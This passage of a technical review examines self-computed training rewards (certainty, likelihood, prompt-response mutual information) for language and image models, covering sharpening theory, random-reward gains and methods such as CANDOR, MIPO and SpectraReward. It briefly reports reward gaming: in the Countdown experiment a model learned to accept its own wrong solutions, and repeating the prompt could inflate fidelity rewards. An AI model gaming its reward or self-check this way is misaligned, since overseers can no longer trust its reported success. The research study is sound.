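Results differed on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.8 per cent on AIME 2025, about the same as greedy decoding at 13.3. On the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0 per cent, below greedy decoding at 11.1. Across all the AIME problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Zenn and Geiping found that probability predicted correctness on MATH500 but not on five other benchmarks, which also suggests that MATH500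 is unusually favourable.

### Coverage of the most probable answer

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) give a computational explanation of how a model can improve without any new information. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. A model can therefore contain a good answer that ordinary sampling rarely produces, and training can make that answer easy to produce.

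They call a model sharpened if, for nearly all prompts, it gives nearly all its probability to the original model's most probable answer, $y^*(x)$. How many samples this takes depends on the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most probable answer has a probability of 1 per cent, about 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the most probable answer is instead 100 tokens long and each token has probability 0.9, $1/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is about 38,000. The coefficient averages $1/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ over prompts, so it can hide large differences between them. If the most probable answer has a probability of 10 per cent for half the prompts and 0.1 per cent for the other half, the coefficient is 505, and nearly all of it comes from the second half.

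Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to that limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes do better. They also prove versions in which the model only has to find an answer that is nearly the most probable.

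None of these theorems implies that the most probable answer is correct. Huang and colleagues treat that as a separate hypothesis and support it with experiments. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. They also show that correct MATH answers from Phi-3.5-mini have higher likelihoods than incorrect ones, but they pool all the problems rather than comparing answers to the same problem. In translation, the most probable output was often empty, so a perfectly sharpened model would often return nothing.

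### How training changes the signal

Jin and colleagues compared two models after 105 updates on programming problems, one trained on self-certainty and the other on test results. Each model generated eight programs per LiveCodeBench problem. They measured how well certainty separated correct programs from incorrect ones with the rank-biserial correlation. This is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the model is more certain of the correct program, minus the share in which it is more certain of the incorrect one. A value of 0.4, for example, means the model is more certain of the correct program in 70% of pairs and of the incorrect one in 30%.

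For all four certainty measures, the separation between correct and incorrect programs was stronger in the model trained on test results. The model trained on self-certainty was more certain of both correct and incorrect programs, and their certainty distributions overlapped more. The other three certainty rewards had the same effect. Training on such a reward gradually destroys the difference in certainty that the reward depends on, which would help explain why the early gains don't last.

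The comparison pools programs from different problems, so it doesn't directly measure the within-problem differences that GRPO uses. It also compares two trained models with each other, not with the model before training, so part of the difference could come from test-based training strengthening the relation.

### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. picked 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one for 100 passes, with average log-probability as the reward. They then checked each copy's greedy answer to see which answer the training had favored.

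In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed correct or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to correct and one from correct to wrong. In the two runs that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward sample alternated between correct and wrong. In the simplest case, then, a certainty reward is useful when the highest-reward sample is usually correct, but three changes are too few to estimate how often answers improve or get worse.

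A model can improve on one problem while training strengthens its mistakes on another. He et al. trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. The greedy answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to correct. Both of these problems had also improved in their own runs, so the model was already close to solving them, and almost any sharpening might have been enough to correct its answers.

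In a larger version of the experiment, He and colleagues used majority voting to train a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answer was consistently wrong on all 32, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. A higher benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that training rewarded correct answers.

### Gains from random rewards

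The strongest warning comes from Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

*Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations. One is that GRPO's limits on the size of each update amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that stronger models benefit more, whatever their family. The third is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

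Tests on newer material at least partly support the third explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), training on freshly generated arithmetic problems produced steady improvement only when the rewards were correct. Random and incorrect rewards gave unstable results or marginal gains. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the model trained on spurious rewards improved most on MATH500 and Minerva Math but showed no discernible gain on LiveMathBench, which the paper uses as a test free of leaked questions. Qwen3-8B also showed signs of having memorized test problems.

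But memorized answers can't be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on "questions" made of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem. Prompts can evidently bring out useful behaviour that even random updates sometimes reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in entropy. Where such training lowers entropy, it would be another way of sharpening the model.

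A gain from a certainty reward therefore means little unless it is compared with the gain from random rewards on the same model, preferably on problems newer than the model. In the few such comparisons, random rewards produced part of RENT's gain and slightly beat the best certainty reward in one of the programming experiments.

Selection experiments don't have this problem, since choosing at random among fixed samples gives only average accuracy. Memorization could still distort them. A memorized solution is both highly probable and correct, so a leaked benchmark would make certainty look like a better guide than it is on new problems. This could partly explain why MATH500 gives such favourable results for Qwen models. It can't explain the gains Kang and colleagues found on LiveBench-Math, which was released after the Llama model they tested.

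### Writing without a correct answer

There is very little evidence on open-ended writing. Kang and colleagues count programming as open-ended because every program is different, but tests still determine which programs are correct. Karan and Du come closer to open-ended writing with AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests for things like recommendations, film reviews and help with emails. GPT-4-turbo judges each response against one of its own, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length.

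| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.82 | 18.15 | 17.65 |

Power sampling improved all three scores, so moderate sharpening can help even when there is no correct answer. Part of the gain may come from removing incoherent text, which ordinary sampling at full temperature often produces. The judge is also a language model, so it may score sharpened answers higher simply because it assigns them high probability.

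Requests for advice and emails also have fairly conventional good answers. A story or poem can succeed in many ways, and its most probable version is likely to be generic. The likelihood trap that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that strong sharpening would make such writing worse. Human readers could compare stories sampled at several values of $\alpha$ to find where the decline begins in current models.

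## Can a self-computed reward avoid the bias?

A certainty reward favours predictable outputs, and an output can be predictable because it fits the prompt or just because it is simple. The main proposal for separating these two causes is to reward how much the prompt raises the output's probability, instead of the probability itself.

### How much the prompt explains

Let $x$ be an output and $c$ a prompt. The joint probability of the two is both $p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$ and $p(c\mid x)\,p(x)$. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives

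$$\log p(x\mid c) - \log p(x) = \log p(c\mid x) - \log p(c)$$

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of the output and the prompt. The left side compares how probable the output is with and without the prompt, where $p(x)$ is an average over all prompts. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the prompt after seeing the output.

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a brick wall", which takes 50 bits to encode for someone who has seen no picture. Here are invented values for three images, in bits:

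| Image | $\log p(x\mid c)$ | $\log p(x)$ | Difference | $\log p(c\mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain red shape | −3,000 | −3,005 | 5 | −45 |
| Detailed bicycle and wall | −9,000 | −9,040 | 40 | −10 |
| Detailed car and wall | −9,100 | −9,095 | −5 | −55 |

The plain shape scores 6,000 bits higher than the bicycle on likelihood. The bicycle scores 35 bits higher when the reward is the log-likelihood with the prompt minus the log-likelihood without it, because the bricks and spokes take nearly as many bits either way and mostly cancel. The car scores below zero because the prompt makes it less likely.

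The difference also has an upper limit, unlike a density, which can grow without bound. Since $p(c\mid x)$ cannot exceed 1, no image can score more than 50 bits on this prompt. $\log p(c)$ is the same for all outputs of one prompt, so GRPO cancels it when it subtracts the group average, and rewarding $\log p(c\mid x)$ alone has the same effect as rewarding the full difference.

If the reference model computes this reward and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy is

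$$\pi^*(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x\mid c)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{1/\beta}$$

This is the distribution that classifier-free guidance with a scale of $w = 1 + 1/\beta$ is meant to sample from. Guidance applies the formula separately at each noise level, so its result differs somewhat, but the similarity raises the question of whether such training achieves anything that stronger guidance would not.

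### An early version for dialogue

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used the same difference to choose replies in conversation. Their model, trained on film subtitles, gave "I don't know" as its most probable reply to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?". They scored replies by

$$\log p(x\mid c) - \lambda \log p(x)$$

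where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score penalizes replies that are common everywhere.

Subtracting $\log p(x)$ also penalizes fluent language, and some of the highest-scoring replies were ungrammatical. Suppose "I don't know" has probability 0.01 after the question about age and 0.005 in general, while "Twenty-five" has 0.001 and 0.00001. They score 1 bit and 6.6 bits, so the specific answer ranks higher, as it should. But a garbled reply with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-15}$ scores 10 bits. Models estimate such tiny probabilities badly, so a large ratio between them is little evidence of a good reply.

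Li and colleagues tried two remedies. The first subtracts the general probability only for the first few words. The second uses an ordinary search to collect likely replies, then reranks them with another model that predicts the message from the reply. On Twitter conversations, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 4.86 with the first remedy and to 5.22 with the second. The number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of words rose from 0.107 to 0.175 and 0.270, respectively. The scores used to choose replies also included a tuned bonus for length, which may account for part of the gain.

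Reinforcement learning has some of the same protection as reranking because it only compares outputs the model produces, and these are rarely garbled unless training has already gone wrong.

### Denoising with and without the prompt

CANDOR, the method that Lee and colleagues propose in place of SOLACE, applies the idea to denoising. It adds noise to a generated image and has the model estimate that noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two mean squared errors:

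$$D = \log \mathrm{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \mathrm{MSE}(c)$$

Suppose a plain image has an error of 0.200 with the prompt and 0.204 without it, and a detailed one has 0.600 and 0.630. SOLACE scores the plain image higher because its error with the prompt is a third as large. CANDOR scores the detailed image higher, 0.049 to 0.020, because the prompt reduces its error by a larger proportion. Multiplying both of an image's errors by the same factor leaves its CANDOR score unchanged.

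$D$ is only loosely a pointwise mutual information. Denoising errors bound the likelihood, and the difference between two bounds may not be close to the difference between the quantities they bound. Lee and colleagues use this connection only as motivation, so the case for CANDOR depends on measurements.

Among images of the same prompt, $D$ ranked the more correct one higher in 60 per cent of GenEval pairs and 63 per cent of text-rendering pairs, while SOLACE's confidence did so at close to the chance rate. The correlation of $D$ with file size was only 0.12 and 0.11. $D$ is still a weak signal, but its mistakes no longer consistently favour simple images. When Lee and colleagues added SOLACE's confidence to $D$, the correlation with file size fell to about −0.47 and the ranking got worse.

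The ranking could probably improve. At the lowest noise level, where the prompt adds little, the ratio was barely better than chance, but CANDOR rescales the five noise levels so that they count equally. Without the rescaling, the ranking improved to 62 and 65 per cent. Lee and colleagues kept it so that CANDOR and SOLACE would differ only in the reward, and did not train a model without it.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 updates on text-rendering prompts, with CANDOR as the only reward. The guidance column below gives the untrained model's best result on each measure across five guidance scales.

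| Score | Untrained | Best guidance | Released SOLACE model | CANDOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.687 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.706 |
| Text rendering | 0.626 | 0.644 | 0.626 | 0.704 |
| CLIPScore (match to prompt) | 0.284 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.38 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 5.45 |
| HPSv2.1 (preference) | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.297 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

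The gain in text rendering is large, and stronger guidance does not reproduce it, even at the scale Lee and colleagues found to work best on the test prompts. However, the model was trained on the same type of prompt. On GenEval, the improvement of 0.019 is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

Some scores fell late in training. Text rendering reached 0.722 after 1,520 updates and then fell to 0.704, while GenEval and CLIPScore were slightly higher after 1,040 updates than after 2,000. The preference scores held steady or rose. These drops are small and come from a single training run, so they could be noise. A longer run would show whether they are the start of a decline.

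The images did not become simpler. Their average PNG size rose by 12 per cent on GenEval prompts and 11 per cent on text prompts, whereas it fell by more than a third in Lee and colleagues' run with SOLACE's reward. CANDOR may even slightly favour detailed images, which would be consistent with its small positive correlation with file size.

A model could also raise $D$ without improving its images, by getting worse at denoising with an empty prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this on a fixed set of images from the untrained model and did not find it. Training slightly lowered the log error with an empty prompt, from −0.9834 to −0.9869, and left the error with the real prompt practically unchanged. The check did not cover the trained model's own images, which are the ones used to compute the reward.

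So far the evidence comes from one image generator. The method needs a model that can work with an empty prompt, and it doubles the network evaluations needed to compute the reward.

### Matched and mismatched prompts

Language models can learn from the same contrast without computing a probability ratio. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, call their method MIPO. The model answers a prompt $c$, and this becomes the preferred answer $x^+$. It also answers an unrelated prompt, and this becomes the rejected answer $x^-$ for $c$. Training then uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs, which minimizes

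$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^+\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x^-\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-\mid c)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model makes matched answers more probable and mismatched ones less probable, relative to the original model.

The best way to tell which of two answers belongs to a prompt is to compare how much more probable each answer is under that prompt than under prompts in general. This ratio is $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, and its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the answer. DPO minimizes its loss when $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals that logarithm up to a constant, so in the ideal case MIPO leads to the same distribution as the reward derived above.

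For personalization, each prompt contains a question and a description of the user. The rejected answer responds to the same question but doesn't use the description or uses someone else's. Contrasting it with the preferred answer rewards what the description adds. In the table, the personalization scores are average win rates over three benchmarks, judged by a language model, with ties counted as wins. The untrained models were also given the user descriptions. SVAMP, like GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems.

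| Model | Personalization | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 → 89.3 | 22.0 → 29.5 | 51.7 → 60.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 → 89.5 | 71.0 → 70.2 | 78.7 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 → 71.2 | 65.5 → 71.0 | 82.3 → 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9 → 71.7 | 84.5 → 89.2 | 90.7 → 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 → 71.4 | 93.5 → 93.0 | 91.3 → 91.7 |

Personalization improved greatly for every model in the table except the biggest. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also won 54 to 62 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version, depending on the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers helped much less, so most of the benefit comes from contrasting them with the rejected answers.

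Nam and colleagues also replaced the rejected answers with random strings of letters and digits. Three of the four models then did little or no better than without training. The fourth, Llama 3B, rose from 83.3 to 90.5 on one benchmark, which has only 84 test cases. It reached 94.8 when the rejected answers were real but mismatched.

Results in mathematics are mixed. Even an exact version of the reward does little to separate correct calculations from incorrect ones, though it can discourage vague or irrelevant answers. Suppose training uses 5,000 equally common problems, and a solution includes details that occur in only one of them. Its probability averaged over all problems is 1/5,000 of its probability under the right problem, so its pointwise mutual information is $\log_2 5000$, or 12.3 bits. A wrong solution with the same details also gets 12.3 bits.

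That fits the pattern in the table, where only the smallest model improved by more than one percentage point on both tests. The GSM8K test had only 200 problems, and Nam and colleagues report results from the best of several ways of choosing rejected answers. For Llama 1B on SVAMP, reusing other problems' answers gave 60.1 per cent, while generating new answers to random problems gave 52.2, barely above the starting score.

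MIPO sometimes beats training on correct answers, but that training seems to have worked badly, since it lowered Qwen2.5 3B's GSM8K score from 84.5 to 69.8 per cent.

MIPO's rejected answers and implied reward come from the original model and stay fixed. Nam and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward that changes during training, the mutual information computed by the model being trained. Average personalization scores changed little for four models and dropped from 47.3 to 36.3 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. They suspect that the model learned to change its probabilities without improving its answers. The two methods use different training algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the reward fixed. CANDOR's reward also came from the model being trained, and it improved images.

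### Reading the prompt back from the image

The right side of the identity suggests showing the finished image to a model that can read images and measuring the probability it assigns to the original prompt. CogView, a text-to-image model from 2021, ranked its own images this way. Two newer methods turn the score into a training reward.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, use X-Omni, which can both generate and interpret images. Their reward, GvU, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that X-Omni gives to the prompt's tokens when it looks at its own image. SpectraReward, from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, is the logarithm of the same kind of average:

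$$R(x, c) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(c_{t+1} \mid c_{\le t},\, x)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The two rewards always put a group of images in the same order if the same model computes them.

Unlike the certainty rewards for text, both score the prompt, which stays the same, so the generator cannot raise the average by shortening it or padding it with predictable words.

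GvU raised X-Omni's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.81 and its score on GenEval++, which has harder prompts with three or more objects, from 0.282 to 0.404. On GenEval++, prompts that combine positions and counts improved most, from 0.150 to 0.525, while simple counting fell from 0.500 to 0.400. A weaker version of X-Omni gained even more on GenEval, from 0.21 to 0.50. It interpreted images as well as the regular version but was much worse at generating them, so a reward based on its own interpretation could improve its generation more.

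Pan and colleagues argue that the reward is sensitive to details because it falls when they delete colours, numbers or positions from the prompt. This test is not convincing, because deleting words changes $\log p(c)$, which cancels only when comparing images for the same prompt. The reward could therefore fall even if the image had nothing to do with the deleted words.

Huang and colleagues ran a better test by keeping the prompt the same and changing the image. When a prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five, the probability of "two" dropped most. When a chair replaced a guitar, the probability of "guitar" fell sharply. They tested only four pairs of images for each kind of error, but the reward responded to the words that the image got wrong.

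Most of their training experiments use BAGEL, another model that reads and generates images. Either BAGEL itself or a separate model can score its images. The table compares three ways of getting a reward from a model that reads images. TIIF-Bench tests how well a generator follows instructions.

| Reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 |
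| Probability of "yes" when asked if the image matches | 83.1 | 77.4 |
| Probability of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 |

Asking the model to judge its images helped little or made results worse, while measuring how well it could predict the prompt from the image helped a lot. When a separate 30-billion-parameter Qwen model did the scoring, BAGEL reached 88.3 on GenEval, slightly below the 89.5 it reached by scoring itself. Scoring with a 235-billion-parameter model gave only 86.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's own ability to read images suits the ones it generates, though the differences are small.

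Part of the new method's lead over earlier work comes from a better training algorithm. An earlier method, which breaks each prompt into questions and checks them one by one, raised BAGEL's GenEval score to 85.0. With the new algorithm, the same question-based reward reached 88.0, and the new reward reached 89.5. The change of reward therefore accounts for only 1.5 of the 4.5 points between the two methods.

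The evidence for SpectraReward is much broader than for CANDOR, with gains on five generators. On GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, Qwen-Image improved from 32.4 to 60.1 and Z-Image from 30.6 to 49.7. The reward in those two runs was not strictly self-computed, because a separate model read the images.

Neither paper reports file sizes, so it is unclear whether these rewards affect image complexity. They don't reward predictable pixels, but a plain picture could still have an advantage. "Two cats" is an obvious caption for an image that shows only two cats. If the image also shows a lamp, a bookcase and a view from the window, other captions become more likely and the prompt's probability falls. Measuring file size within each prompt's group, as Lee and colleagues did for CANDOR, would show whether the rewards favor simpler images.

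### Fidelity to the prompt is not quality

An output can reveal its prompt perfectly and still be bad. The easiest way to reveal the prompt is to repeat it. An answer that opens by restating the question could score close to the maximum regardless of what follows, and so could an image that displays the prompt as a caption. None of these papers directly tests for this.

One example from Nam and colleagues suggests that the risk is real. The user asks for answers that are thoughtful about dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health-related matters. The trained model explains why someone wants a salad under the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters". The answer is specific to the user, but it mostly repeats the user's words. A single example can't show that training caused this. Counting the words shared by the descriptions and the answers, before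 and after training, would be more informative.

The reward also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If someone asks why Sydney is the capital of Australia, an answer that accepts the mistake identifies the question at least as well as one that says the capital is Canberra. Lee and colleagues raise the related safety concern that CANDOR can strengthen harmful content if a prompt asks for it.

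Two pictures can make the prompt equally easy to guess even if one has ugly lighting and a misshapen hand, so the reward doesn't directly measure beauty either. CANDOR did raise the aesthetic and preference scores, perhaps because badly formed images are often hard to match to their prompts. That effect would help a generator with obvious faults, but it gives no reason to expect steady improvement once the images are well formed.

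### Aiming for a target likelihood

Another possible remedy is to keep likelihood but stop rewarding it beyond a certain level. In the spirit of the typicality test, the reward could be

$$r(x) = -\left|-\tfrac{1}{N}\log_2 p(x) - h\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of pixel values or tokens and $h$ is a target code length. With the Glow model from the earlier experiments and a target of 3.464 bits per dimension, an average CIFAR-10 photograph would score 0, a flat grey image −2.9 and random noise −12.3. Neither blank images nor noise would pay off.

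This does not seem to be an established training method, although someone may have tried it. The most similar work is *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025), which fine-tunes a model until the average of a chosen statistic reaches a target, while keeping the model as close as possible to the original. The solution multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{\alpha h(x)}$, where $h(x)$ is now the statistic and $\alpha$ is chosen so that the average meets the target.

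If the statistic were the original model's own log-likelihood, this factor would be $p(x)^{\alpha}$ and the result would be proportional to $p(x)^{1+\alpha}$, which is ordinary sharpening with a fixed stopping point. The earlier example had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an average log-likelihood of −1.485 bits. A target of −1.314 bits gives $\alpha = 1$, so sharpening stops at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 instead of continuing until one output has all the probability. A target below −1.485 would make $\alpha$ negative and flatten the distribution.

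A target likelihood would prevent the worst collapses, but it doesn't measure whether an output is good. A photograph of the wrong subject can match the target exactly. The target would also have to vary with the prompt, since an image of a snowfield should be plainer than one of a street market. If it were based on the model's own average outputs, it would mostly preserve their existing faults. A target likelihood therefore makes more sense as a safeguard alongside another reward than as the only reward.

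### Checks outside the model

He et al. expect more from rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence. Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Tests can check a program, a proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a computer can test a proposed integral by evaluating it numerically at a few points. These checks stay just as reliable as the model improves, whereas a certainty reward changes with the model it is supposed to judge.

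Their own experiment is a borderline case. In the Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 42 from 3, 5 and 9. Finding $(5+9)\times 3$ takes some searching, but it is easy to check. They had small Qwen3 models solve such puzzles and then judge their own solutions as right or wrong, with that verdict as the reward. This worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Around update 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model learned to make itself accept wrong solutions, but they later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

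He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, although the model still does the judging. The reward depends on the model's ability to check answers, and the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. The instruction-tuned version worked with both and improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. A self-computed reward can evidently be informative if checking is much easier than solving, but here a few lines of ordinary code would check the answers without error.

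*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise for questions with a known answer. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability it then assigns to the reference answer. Reasoning that raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward by 2.3 nats. As with SpectraReward, the scored text is fixed, so padding cannot dilute it. But the reference answer comes from outside the model, so confidence in a wrong answer is not rewarded.

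For images, Lee and colleagues' results can be compared directly with those of models trained on outside checks. Others had trained the same version of Stable Diffusion with the GenEval object detector as the reward, and it scored 0.94 on GenEval, compared with 0.71 for CANDOR. A model rewarded for legible text scored 0.92 on text rendering, compared with 0.70 for CANDOR. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the two models with outside rewards were trained on the same kind of check that later graded them, but the gap is still very large.

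However, the detector only checks what it can detect, and the model trained on it scored slightly below the untrained one on the aesthetic score and HPSv2.1. When Lee and colleagues continued its training with CANDOR, HPSv2.1 rose from 0.280 to 0.305 and the aesthetic score from 5.33 to 5.52. GenEval fell from 0.94 to 0.92, and UnifiedReward, another preference score, fell from 3.27 to 3.20. On the model trained for legible text, CANDOR left text rendering at 0.92 and raised most other scores, but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.24.
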